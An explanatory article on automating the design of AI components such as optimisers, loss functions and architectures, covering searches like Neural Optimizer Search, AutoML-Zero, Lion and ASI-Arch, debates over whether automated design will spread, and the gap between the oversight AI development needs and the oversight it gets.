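# Automated Design of Learning Algorithms and Other AI Components, and What It Means for Oversight of AI Development

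## The parts of an AI system and how their design is automated

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program sets the parameters by repeatedly comparing the model's output with data and adjusting them to reduce the error. People have traditionally designed the form of the function, the data, the measure of error, the formula for the adjustments, and the software that runs the process. In automated design, a search or learning process, rather than a person, produces and selects the form of one of these components.

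Researchers have been automating the design of learning algorithms since at least 1994. That year, Bengio and colleagues used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs through random variation and selection, to find a learning rule for a network of four neurons, as Real, Liang and colleagues recount in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). Such searches now involve larger models and cover a wider range of components.

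### What there is to choose

A very small model can show where most of the design choices are made. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) fits the whole algorithm of a GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, into 200 lines of Python. The program learns from a list of about 32,000 first names and then makes up new ones.

One training step goes like this. The program takes a name, say "emma", and runs the model along it letter by letter. At each position the model gives a probability to each of 27 possible next symbols (26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name). The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the symbol that really comes next. A model that guesses at random has p = 1/27 and a loss of about 3.3; one that gave the right letter an even chance would have a loss of 0.69. The program then computes the gradient g, which records for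 every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Last comes the update rule, which turns gradients into changes. The simplest is gradient descent:

θ ← θ − αg

Here θ is a parameter and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Karpathy uses a more elaborate rule, Adam, which keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, it reads:

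m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − αm / (√v + ε)

Dividing by √v evens out the steps, so a parameter whose gradients are usually large does not move far more than the others. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. After 1,000 steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the loss has fallen to roughly 2.37 and the model produces names such as "kamon" and "karai".

Large systems involve the same choices and a few more.

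| Component | In microgpt | In a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 32,000 names | Trillions of tokens (word fragments) of filtered web pages, books and code |
| Architecture | One layer, 4,192 parameters | Often 100 layers or more, hundreds of billions of parameters |
| Loss function | −log p of the next letter | −log p of the next token, with other losses in later stages |
| Optimiser and its update rule | Adam | Usually AdamW, a variant of Adam; lately also Muon |
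| Schedule | Learning rate falls in a straight line from 0.01 | Warm-up and decay, adjusted to the size of the model |
| Reward | None | Scores for the model's answers from people, another model or a program |
| Low-level code | Plain Python, one number at a time | Specialised routines (kernels) for graphics processors |
| Surrounding software | A short loop that samples names | Tools, memory, workflows and systems for serving users |

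Some of these choices affect what the model learns, and others affect only how fast the computation runs. A kernel such as FlashAttention does the same mathematics as the slower version in less time. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to speed up training and inference software, therefore fixes the workload and the required quality and scores only efficiency. The software around a finished model is called the harness. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) include in it the workflows, memory, skills, tools and runtime controls that organise calls to the model. Changing the harness can make an agent much more useful without changing the model's parameters.

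The loss function, update rule and schedule together make up the learning algorithm. Researchers pay it special attention because an improvement, such as a better update rule, helps every later training run that uses it, including the run that produces the next AI system.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Training is a loop that improves a model under a given design. Automated design puts a second loop around it. Write d for a design (an update rule, for instance), 𝒟 for the set of designs the search may consider, θ(d) for the parameters that training with d produces, and S for a score. The outer loop looks for

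d⋆ = arg max S(θ(d)), over all d in 𝒟

and every evaluation of S(θ(d)) requires the inner loop, a training run with design d, to finish first. *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) gives the usual form of the two objectives. The inner loop minimises error on training data, while the outer loop minimises error on separate validation data, usually added up over several tasks. The separation matters. If the outer loop scored designs on the training data, it would favour whatever helped a model to memorise.

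Real and colleagues describe a simple evolutionary version that is easy to apply to Karpathy's model. Suppose a population holds a hundred variants of his optimiser, each with the loss it reached on 2,000 names kept out of training. In each round, the search program draws ten variants at random and takes the best as the parent. Say the parent is plain Adam, with a loss of 2.37. The program copies it and makes one random edit, replacing m / (√v + ε) with the sign of m, so that every parameter moves by the same amount. It trains a fresh model for 1,000 steps with the edited rule and measures a loss of 2.34 (an invented figure) on the 2,000 names. It then adds the edited variant to the population and drops the oldest member. No step requires an explanation of why the new rule works.

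The inner loop takes most of the computation. A search can test thousands of candidates if each takes a minute, but training a frontier model occupies thousands of processors for months, and nobody can repeat that thousands of times. Searches therefore use proxy tasks, small training runs that stand in for the large one. Real and colleagues shrank images from 3,072 input numbers to between 8 and 256. This and some other shortcuts let them test thousands of algorithms per second on each processor core. However, the candidate that performs best on the proxy task may not be the best on the real one.

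### Four kinds of outer loop

Random and evolutionary search over formulas is the oldest approach. The candidates are equations or short programs, so a person can read the result, and the usual term is symbolic search. Real and colleagues started from empty programs and allowed 65 basic operations, none beyond high-school mathematics. Good algorithms in this space are extremely scarce: even for a trivial task they can be as rare as one in 10¹². Random sampling makes little headway against such odds, but evolution got as far as two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. Starting from a good human design helps a great deal, though not enough to make the method cheap. The search behind Lion, the best-known optimiser from symbolic search, evaluated about 30,000 candidates in a single run despite such a start, according to Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn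 Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

Gradient descent can also optimise the training process itself. Take a model with one parameter, θ, and the loss ½θ². The gradient is θ, so one step of gradient descent from θ₀ with learning rate α leads to (1 − α)θ₀, and the loss becomes ½(1 − α)²θ₀². The derivative of this loss with respect to α is −(1 − α)θ₀², which is negative as long as α is below 1. The outer loop should therefore raise the learning rate until it reaches 1, where a single step lands on the minimum. The same calculation works with thousands of numbers in place of α. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) replaced the update rule with a learned optimiser, a recurrent neural network that takes in gradients and outputs parameter changes, and trained that network according to how well the resulting runs went. DiscoRL, a more recent rule for reinforcement learning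 (training by reward), came from a related search. Over long runs these derivatives tend to explode or vanish, so researchers usually stop the calculation after a fixed number of steps, which biases the result, as Goldie and colleagues note. An alternative is to perturb the network's weights at random many times and move towards the perturbations that scored well. Experiments with either method can take thousands of months of processor time.

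In the third approach, a language model writes the mutations. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the standard example, and *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes one of its rounds. The system draws a promising program from a database and shows it to the language model, which proposes an edit. The system applies the edit, runs the new program through an evaluator, and stores the program and its score for later rounds. A language model's edits are far better than random ones, so these searches typically evaluate tens of candidate learning algorithms, whereas symbolic evolution needs thousands. They do not always find an improvement, however. When *CliffSearch* (2026) used a search of this kind to evolve only the optimiser, keeping a small language model and its data fixed, two of the four runs found no acceptable optimiser that beat Adam, the one they started from.

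Research agents have the most freedom. A research agent is a language model with tools that proposes, codes and runs machine-learning experiments, and decides what to try next and when to stop. In autoresearch, a public code repository, the agent directly edits the training code of a small language model. This approach already overlaps with the previous one. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) places persistent agents inside an evolutionary search and gives each a second, unscored file for testing hypotheses about the program it is trying to improve.

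### Tuning, rule changes and AI assistance

Karpathy sets β₁ to 0.85, so a search that tries 0.8 and 0.9 instead is tuning a number, while one that replaces the division by √v with a sign operation is changing the update rule. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, defining a hyperparameter as a number that the training algorithm takes as given and an algorithmic change as one that rewrites the algorithm. The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it is algorithmic, since one line can replace a learning rule and a thousand-line reorganisation can leave learning unchanged. The benchmark counts changes to the loss, the supervision, the update rule and the data as algorithmic, but not changes to the length of training, the hyperparameters, the choice among saved models or the amount of trainable capacity.

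*A Bridge Between Hyperparameter Optimization and Learning-to-learn* (2017) points out that tuning and learning a rule are mathematically the same two-level problem, differing only in what d stands for. The distinction still matters for evidence, because automatic tuning has been routine for years, and a gain from better numbers is little evidence that a machine can design an algorithm. One way to separate the two is to run a control that only tunes. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for new optimisers and also ran an evolution that could alter only the constants in AdamW. Even with four times the compute, this control did clearly worse than the full search.

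Some cases are hard to classify. In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026), an agent switched a live recommender from one established optimiser, Adagrad, to another, RMSprop, and results improved. The agent chose the new update rule but did not design it, since people had invented RMSprop long before.

The opposite arrangement, in which AI produces options and a person selects among them, is ordinary AI assistance. Liu and colleagues break improvement into proposing, evaluating, selecting and applying changes, which helps show who does what. An engineer who asks a chatbot for ten ideas, tries three and keeps one has handed over only the proposing. If an evaluator's score decides which candidate survives, and the next candidate builds on that one, the search is doing the design. Statistics on AI-written code don't distinguish between these cases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan,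 Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Alphabet that AI generates half of new code at Google, which would be true even if people there still chose every loss function and optimiser.

### Five tests for a general pattern

Showing that automated design is a general pattern in AI development would take more than a few striking discoveries. The evidence would be stronger if the discovered designs covered many components, beat tuned baselines, transferred to larger scale, were adopted in real training runs, and came from searches with little human contribution.

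Signs of breadth are the easiest to find. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) lists work by agents on machine-learning engineering, processor kernels, algorithms and harnesses, and *MLS-Bench* (2026) offers 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning, each confined to one component. Lists like these show what people have tried to use agents for. Success has to be checked separately for each component, because an agent's success at writing kernels is not evidence that it can design loss functions.

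The check needs a tuned baseline, which is the human-designed method given the same compute and the same amount of tuning as the new one. This is easy to get wrong. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats a weight matrix as a whole rather than as separate numbers. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, so testing it at AdamW's setting would have made it look worse than it is. Similarly, a poorly tuned baseline makes a new method look better than it is. Chi and colleagues match compute strictly, giving the original algorithm the same hardware and the same twelve hours of training as the agent's version. They match tuning less strictly, since the agent has had four hours to experiment and nobody spends four hours tuning the original.

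A design found on proxy tasks transfers if it still helps on new tasks and at larger scale. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) shows how transfer could fail. Its search tested update rules on 500-step runs and selected one with β₂ = 0.936, where Adam's usual value is 0.999. A running average with coefficient β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) steps, so the evolved rule averages over about 16 steps and the usual one over about 1,000. A short average may well suit a 500-step run, but it may not suit a run of a million steps, and the paper recommends tests on longer training.

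Adoption is stronger evidence than a benchmark result, because a bad choice in a large training run can waste millions of dollars. Muon, which reportedly has about twice AdamW's compute efficiency in pretraining, was used to train the Kimi K2 models and, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. People designed Muon, so its adoption is not evidence for automated design, but it sets the standard that a machine-designed optimiser would have to meet. A lack of known adoption is weaker evidence, since companies keep many details of their training private.

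Results also differ in how much of the work people still did. A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a description of the problem, a first program and an evaluator. In the mathematical projects that *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied, experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that steered the system to valid solutions. Human ideas also enter through the set 𝒟. Real and colleagues warn that a search built from expert-made parts will favour expert-made answers. They started instead from empty programs and elementary operations, which required much less human work but confined them to very small tasks. A result can therefore involve little human work and still transfer poorly.

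### Oversight and the oversight gap

None of the five tests measures whether people remain in charge of a process they no longer carry out themselves. Chan and colleagues define terms for discussing this. An actor has oversight of AI research and development to the extent that it understands the process and exercises informed control over it to get the desired outputs, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs, and the oversight gap is that demand minus the oversight that takes place. Oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, staff time and tools available, is a separate quantity because an organisation can have capacity and not use it.

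Suppose a search proposes 40 changes to a company's training code each week, and each needs an hour of an engineer's attention. The demand for oversight is 40 hours a week. The engineers have the capacity for 25 hours, but they are busy with other work and spend only 10. The gap between demand and actual oversight is 30 hours, and hiring more engineers would not close it if they also spent their time on other work. Real demand is harder to measure because people disagree about how much delay or expense a given amount of safety is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore look at changes in demand rather than its absolute level, and propose fourteen metrics for tracking automation and its effects.

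Automation could narrow or widen the oversight gap. It can give researchers more time for review, and AI agents leave logs and can be monitored continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. But agents can also produce more experiments and code than anyone can check, and companies may employ fewer people to check them. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge that comes from doing the work.

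The kind of component also affects how well an engineer can understand it. If a search replaces the division in Karpathy's optimiser with the sign function, an engineer can read the new rule in one line and work out what it does to each step. If the search puts a recurrent neural network there, the engineer can still test it, reject it or switch it off, but this control is not very informed, because the engineer can't tell from the network's weights why the model's parameters moved as they did.

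## Theoretical arguments about whether automated design will spread

The size of the oversight problem depends on how far automated design spreads. A company could tolerate one component that its engineers don't fully understand, but dozens would be harder to manage. People were debating how widely automated design would be used long before there was much to measure, and both sides rely on assumptions that later experiments can check.

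### The case for spread

The oldest version of the argument comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on self-improving programs for almost forty years. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) begins with his diploma thesis, which applied genetic programming to itself. One level evolved programs for a task, the level above evolved better ways of evolving programs, and further levels sat above those. In 1994 he merged the levels into a single learner. It draws its actions from a probability distribution over programs, and some instructions in those programs change the distribution, including the part that governs future changes. A surrounding procedure keeps only the changes that increase the learner's reward per unit of time. The changes are difficult to judge because an early one may bring no reward by itself but make a valuable later one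 possible.

Schmidhuber counts a system as true meta-learning (learning to learn) only if its starting algorithm is a program in a universal programming language that can rewrite itself in any way a computer can carry out. A system that only adjusts its own mutation rates doesn't qualify. He sees few limits to what a good learner of this kind could learn, including the tricks that human designers now build in. He argues that this is possible but doesn't estimate how long the learning would take. He also grants that people invented and hardwired the most widely used learning algorithms, even though computing has become about a hundred million times cheaper since his thesis.

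Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the falling cost of computing explains a pattern repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first and then stops helping, and a more general method that can use more computation overtakes it. Massive search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had relied on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. According to Sutton, researchers design for the computers they have because their projects end before computing gets much cheaper. He recommends building in only "meta-methods", general procedures that can discover the rest.

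This lesson may not apply to the design of learning algorithms. In each of Sutton's examples, a machine learned or searched for facts about its task, such as which chess positions are good, but a person wrote the procedure for learning or searching.

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) expects that the components of machine learning systems will come to be learned rather than designed by hand, as happened in computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand. Then they hand-designed detectors for edges and textures and let a machine learn to combine them, and from about 2012 they trained whole systems from data. Clune proposes an AI-generating algorithm that would learn the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training environments. He argues that researchers who design components by hand rarely mention the later stage of combining dozens or hundreds of them, when a component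 that works well with some may fail with others. He also points out that natural selection, a simple procedure, produced general intelligence, though it took an enormous amount of computation.

Clune thinks the automated path is more likely to reach general AI first, but he is highly uncertain, and he expects hand-designed systems to perform better in the near and middle term. The success of human-designed systems since 2019 is therefore only weak evidence against his view, though it is hard to say what would be strong evidence against it.

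A separate argument concerns learning algorithms in particular. A better update rule helps every later training run, including those inside the next search, so the gains could compound. Suppose each search finds a rule that cuts the compute needed for training by 10%. After ten searches, a run needs 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the original compute, and each search can test about 11% more candidates than the one before with the same compute. However, this assumes that the savings don't shrink. If each search saves half as large a share as the last (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total saving levels off at about 19%. The argument doesn't establish which case is more realistic.

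### Byrnes's case for human designers

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, responds to a comparison that is common in writing on AI safety. According to this comparison, evolution was an automated search that produced the human brain, so gradient descent or some other search might likewise produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in every area, in a form its makers don't understand. Byrnes accepts that searches may well be part of AGI development when they choose numbers or architectures within an algorithm that people wrote. He doubts that the automated search, or "outer loop", will be the "lead designer" that works out how the algorithm operates without the programmers understanding it.

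In his view, automated design suits algorithms that are extremely complicated but take little compute to run. Image classifiers fit this description because they have to capture the shape and colouring of trucks and everything else in the world, yet can run thousands of times a second. A learning algorithm has neither property, since it can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and works by simple, general principles that a person can figure out, such as gradient descent.

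Slow tests also limit how much information an outer-loop search receives. Choosing the best of 10,000 candidates provides about 13 bits of information (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13), equivalent to 13 yes-or-no decisions. If one test of an early AGI takes weeks or months, as Byrnes expects, the search will collect only dozens of bits. That is enough to set some numbers in a human-designed algorithm but far too little to invent an unfamiliar one. The programmers would also inspect each result, form hypotheses and change the algorithm themselves instead of waiting for the search to do it.

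Readers of the essay replied with counterexamples. One cited a 2021 search by Co-Reyes and colleagues that arrived at temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a program uses later predictions of reward to correct earlier ones. Byrnes answered that the search supplied only a loss function of at most 104 bits, which had to fit into what he guessed were thousands of lines of human-written code, and that the researchers had made sure their set of candidates included temporal-difference learning. The search was not trivial, since 104 bits allow 2¹⁰⁴ formulas (about 2 × 10³¹), far too many to test one by one. But the researchers could write down its output and explain why it made sense, which fits Byrnes's view.

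Others brought up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gradient descent produced this ability without anyone programming it, so it looks like a learning algorithm found by automated search. Byrnes accepts this in a sense, but he doesn't think it is the right kind of learning algorithm for AGI, because the model can't keep expanding its knowledge without further training. Learning from a prompt also doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't replace the optimiser or loss function that engineers choose.

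Byrnes's last argument is that searching over a neural network's weights could produce a slow algorithm, because the result has to run as a neural network, mostly by multiplying matrices. If the best algorithm needs to sort a list, the network has to do it with matrix multiplications, which could be orders of magnitude slower than ordinary code. One commenter expected the slowdown to be well below a factor of ten if engineers chose the network to suit their hardware. The argument counts against learned optimisers but not against symbolic search, which already returns ordinary code.

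Byrnes's essay is partly out of date. He wrote that every learning algorithm his readers had heard of was a human invention. Lion and DiscoRL are now exceptions, and DiscoRL's rule is a trained network, so people can't read it like a formula. Language models have also made the search easier. A model that proposes an edit has already learned from much of the research literature, so the score is only needed to choose among sensible ideas, and 13 bits are much more useful for that than for choosing among random formulas. This strengthens the argument that automated design will spread. It also means that the resulting designs rely heavily on human work and are written in code that people can read, as Byrnes would expect.

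Byrnes continues to hold, in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, that today's language models are not AGI and still have large gaps in long-range planning and execution. According to *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, he has also suggested replacing evolution in the analogy with an intelligent designer, "Ev", who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then stays away for 100,000 years.

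### What the outer loop costs

If each test costs a fraction f of a full training run, a search that tests N candidates costs as much as N × f full runs. For example, testing 10,000 candidates at one hundred-thousandth of the cost of a full run each would cost a tenth of a full run. A design that made training 10% cheaper would recover the cost of that search in the first full run that used it.

If the advantage of a good design doesn't show in such small runs and the proxy must be 1,000 times larger, each test takes 1% of the compute of a full run, and the same search takes as much compute as 100 full runs.

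| Cost of one test, as a share of a full run | Cost of 10,000 tests, in full runs | Tests affordable for a tenth of a full run | Full runs needed to repay 10,000 tests at a 10% saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

No developer trains a thousand frontier models with the same design. If the last row is right, a developer can test only about ten ideas, which is too few for a broad search, so most of the work is choosing which ideas to test.

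Developers usually get around this by testing in stages. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) calls its version a Ladder of Scales. Its language-model agents proposed 1,162 architectures, and the system tested them at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters, with fewer designs tested at each larger size. The best designs beat known ones such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine benchmarks. In the example above, a developer who tested 10,000 designs at the smallest size and only the best ten at the largest would use the equivalent of 0.2 full runs (0.1 for each stage) instead of 100. But a design that does well only at larger sizes would be eliminated in the first stage.

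### The record of architecture search

Neural architecture search has the longest track record for checking these arguments. The first searches over deep networks trained every candidate in full, which took thousands of GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day). In 2019, Clune pointed to an architecture found by search that held the record on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark that people had worked on intensively for years.

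Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, examined how much of this success came from the search methods. They drew architectures at random from the usual sets of candidates and stopped training the weak ones early. This random search reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 56.4 on a text benchmark, against a published 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method. On a benchmark of small images, its error was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. Another method, DARTS, still did better. But when the random candidates shared one set of weights, a technique from the more elaborate methods, random search set a new record for architecture search on the text benchmark and roughly matched DARTS on the images. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers that introduced search methods, and none provided everything needed to reproduce its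 results exactly.

Random search is still automated design, so this doesn't show that people would have done better by hand. But it suggests that the more sophisticated search methods added little to what was already in the set of candidates, which people had drawn up. For the text benchmark, each candidate was a small cell of eight nodes with four standard functions to choose from. When Real and colleagues started from empty programs instead, random sampling made almost no progress.

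Meanwhile, in 2017, people invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A search over eight-node recurrent cells could never have found it, because such cells cannot express it. Byrnes cites the transformer as an example of how AI progress happens, and it supports his argument here, since people supplied the most important new idea while search found good arrangements of familiar parts.

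Language models loosen this restriction, since they can write a candidate as new code. Much of the recent work is on alternatives to the transformer's attention layer, which compares each token with all earlier ones and so needs a lot of computation on long texts. Linear attention instead keeps a memory of fixed size, and designers have to decide what the model writes into that memory, what it erases and how it reads the contents.

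In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 such experiments with a system named ASI-Arch. At 20 million parameters, 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. The researchers took about 150 of these to 340 million parameters, where 105 set new best results in their comparison, and then trained five at 1.3 billion. Averaged over 14 tests, the five beat DeltaNet by between 0.07 and 0.97 percentage points, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat it by 0.34. On average the five gained 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search and 0.29 on new ones, so part of the improvement may be specific to the search's own benchmarks. The system could also consult a digest of about 100 papers on linear attention, and when the researchers used a language model to trace the origin of each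 design idea, it traced about half to this digest.

More than a year later, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave a similar problem to 16 agents in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. All the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, but each had a profile from a different scientific field. In 80 rounds, the agents tested 63 candidate architectures at 150 million parameters. The winning candidate adds a second, simpler memory to Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category of test.

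The small runs picked a good architecture but were a poor guide to its strengths. Accuracy on synthetic retrieval tests rose by 4.0 points at the small size but by only 0.4 at the larger. Common-sense reasoning got slightly worse at the small size but improved by 1.9 points at the larger. The choice of score also affected the outcome. When a second search optimised only for next-token prediction, its winner did much better on one text benchmark but worse on the other, and worse on reasoning and retrieval. The organisation of the search seemed to matter more than it had in Li and Talwalkar's tests. Without the scientific profiles, the best score on the team's combined measure fell from 1.04 to 0.54, though this compares one run with another, and search results vary between runs.

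The amount of computation required is more encouraging for automated design. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so each small run used about 1/58 as much as the larger one, and all 63 together used slightly more than one larger run. A model with 300 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 23,000 times as much computation as that larger run. Not counting the computation used by the agents themselves, the whole search would take about one twenty-thousandth as much as training such a model, so a developer could run hundreds of similar searches. But going from 150 million to 1.3 billion parameters already rearranged the gains, and these results don't show what would happen with another 23,000-fold increase in computation.

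### Where the experts at CSET's workshop disagreed

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, summarise a closed workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. People from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed any use of AI that speeds up AI research, a broader subject than automated design. Among participants with strong views, one group expected rapid progress towards very high automation and AI far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that levels off while people are still better in some key areas. Participants still broadly agreed that the extreme scenarios are possible and deserve preparation now.

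The participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds. In the "explosion" model, AI does a growing share of the research, and the extra speed soon overcomes whatever bottlenecks remain, so that research goes 10 times faster than with people alone, then 100 times, then 1,000. In the "fizzle" model AI also takes over the work, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next, much like the shrinking savings from better update rules. A third model applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by

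1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of research work (p) 100 times faster (s), research as a whole goes only 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would make it at most 5 times faster. In the last model, the "expanding pie", progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI can't yet make, so people remain central even if research moves very fast.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the tasks that AI does now are typical of the rest. Those who expect fast progress think that each newly automated task helps to automate the next. Sceptics reply that AI has so far taken over tasks that are unusually easy to describe and assess. Architecture search fits that description well, because it can't begin until someone has chosen how to score candidates. Computing power could also be a bottleneck, and a serious one for design searches if proxies have to be large.

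Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance, since each side can explain away the other's evidence. The ASI-Arch results, for instance, can be read either way. The number of record-setting designs grew almost in proportion to the number of experiments, which an optimist could read as a sign that more computing power reliably produces more discoveries. A sceptic could answer that the number of designs above a fixed bar can keep rising while the best design hardly improves, and that half of the ideas came from human papers. Toner and colleagues suggest watching several signs, including what happens to human researchers. If they keep having to take on new, hard-to-automate work as AI takes over the old, that would be some evidence for the expanding pie.

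## Experiments that search for readable optimisers and loss functions

Architecture searches mostly rearranged parts that people had supplied. Searches for update rules and loss functions can be more open, because these can be written in a few lines of ordinary arithmetic. The results are also short enough for a person to read and simplify. Google researchers ran three influential searches of this kind between 2017 and 2023, and since 2024 several groups have used language models to propose the candidates.

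### Neural Optimizer Search

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent neural network to write update rules. At each step, the network picks two inputs, a function to apply to each, and an operation to combine the results. The inputs include the gradient g, its square and cube, running averages of all three, and the complete updates of Adam and RMSProp. The functions include exponentials, logarithms and clipping. A rule can have up to three steps, and later steps can reuse earlier results. The search space typically contained between a million and ten billion rules.

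To score a rule, the system used it to train a two-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. It tried seven learning rates for one pass each, trained for five passes with the best one, and measured accuracy on held-out images. This took less than ten minutes. The network that wrote the rule received the accuracy as a reward, which made it more likely to write similar rules. A search usually converged within a day on 100 processors.

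The factor e^(sign(g)·sign(m)) appeared in five of the ten best rules. The simplest of them is

θ ← θ − α · g · e^(sign(g)·sign(m))

where m is the running average of the gradient. If the new gradient has the same sign as the average, the step becomes e ≈ 2.72 times larger. If the signs differ, it shrinks to 0.37 times its size. The rule therefore speeds up where gradients are consistent and slows down where they keep flipping, and it stores one running average per parameter where Adam stores two.

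On a much larger image network trained for 300 passes through the training data, this rule reached 92.8% accuracy, against 92.1% for gradient descent with momentum and 90.1% for Adam. Bello and colleagues had tried dozens of their top rules on that network and dropped the weak ones, so the 92.8% partly reflects this selection. A more demanding test used Google's translation system, whose settings had been tuned for Adam. The new rule still raised the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 24.5 to 25.0.

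The advantage did not hold when Chen and colleagues tested the rule six years later on vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every optimiser. With the larger of two models, PowerSign, as the rule was by then known, reached 78.95% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.12% for AdamW.

### AutoML-Zero

Neural Optimizer Search included Adam itself among its building blocks, whereas AutoML-Zero, the search by Real and colleagues that started from empty programs, offered only elementary operations. Each candidate program has three functions: Setup prepares the memory, Predict produces an answer, and Learn changes the memory after each example. Evolution can edit lines in all three, so it can change the model as well as the learning rule.

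One experiment shows how the choice of tasks can force an evolutionary search to find a learning algorithm. The data came from "teacher" neural networks with random weights, and a program scored well if it reproduced a teacher's outputs. With a single teacher, evolution wrote that teacher's weights into the program. With 100 teachers, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution found code that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients in a neural network. This code was easier to find because the search could use only the operations that a two-layer network needs.

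They then gave the search its full set of operations and tasks that each involved sorting real pictures into two categories. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of categories. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on full-size pictures, against 82.22% for the hand-designed network. The comparison is good because tuning the hand-designed network used as much computation as finding and tuning the evolved program. The program also won on three other image collections, though by only 0.4 points on one of them. Both the program and the hand-designed network are far from modern systems, since the search space can't express convolutions, a basic part of many image networks.

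The winning program added noise to its inputs, normalised its gradients and accumulated its weights over the course of training. Researchers already used techniques similar to all three. In other experiments, a falling learning rate evolved in all 30 runs when programs had only 10 passes over 800 examples, but in only 3 of 30 when they had 100 passes. Using short training runs as a proxy for longer ones can therefore favour methods that suit short training.

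Using an evolved program on a new task took manual work. Some programs calculated an important setting from an expression that happened to give a good value on the search tasks but might not on others. Real and colleagues had to find these lines and replace each expression with a tunable constant.

### How the search found Lion

Chen and colleagues kept the evolutionary method but searched only for optimisers and scored them on more realistic tasks. Each candidate is a program that takes a parameter, its gradient, the learning rate and two stored variables, and returns an update and new values for the stored variables. Each line calls one of about 45 mathematical functions. Unlike programs in Bello and colleagues' narrower search space, these can change how their running averages work, which mattered a great deal for Lion.

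The search starts from AdamW with a population of 1,000 programs. Each round draws two programs at random, takes the better one as the parent, and edits it by inserting, deleting or altering one line. Starting from AdamW was important because the best of two million randomly sampled programs was still clearly worse than it.

By the end of a search, about 70% of a typical program's lines have no effect on its output. The search leaves them in because a useful change may need several edits, and a line that does nothing yet can become part of that change. To save computation, the system calculates a fingerprint of what each program does and reuses the score if an equivalent program has already been tested, so only 20,000 to 30,000 of the 200,000 to 300,000 programs in a search need training runs.

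The proxy tasks were training a three-layer vision transformer on a tenth of ImageNet and training a two-layer language model. Each took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips, while the tasks the optimiser was intended for could be more than 10,000 times larger. The researchers ran five searches starting from AdamW, then another round starting from the best result, using about 3,000 chip-days in total.

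Many programs improved on the proxy tasks while getting worse on larger ones. This overfitting began early in about half of 50 runs, and the runs that overfitted late tended to produce the optimisers that generalised best. To screen out overfitted programs, the researchers added a selection stage in which a promising program had to beat the baseline on a task 10 times larger before they tried it on one 100 times larger.

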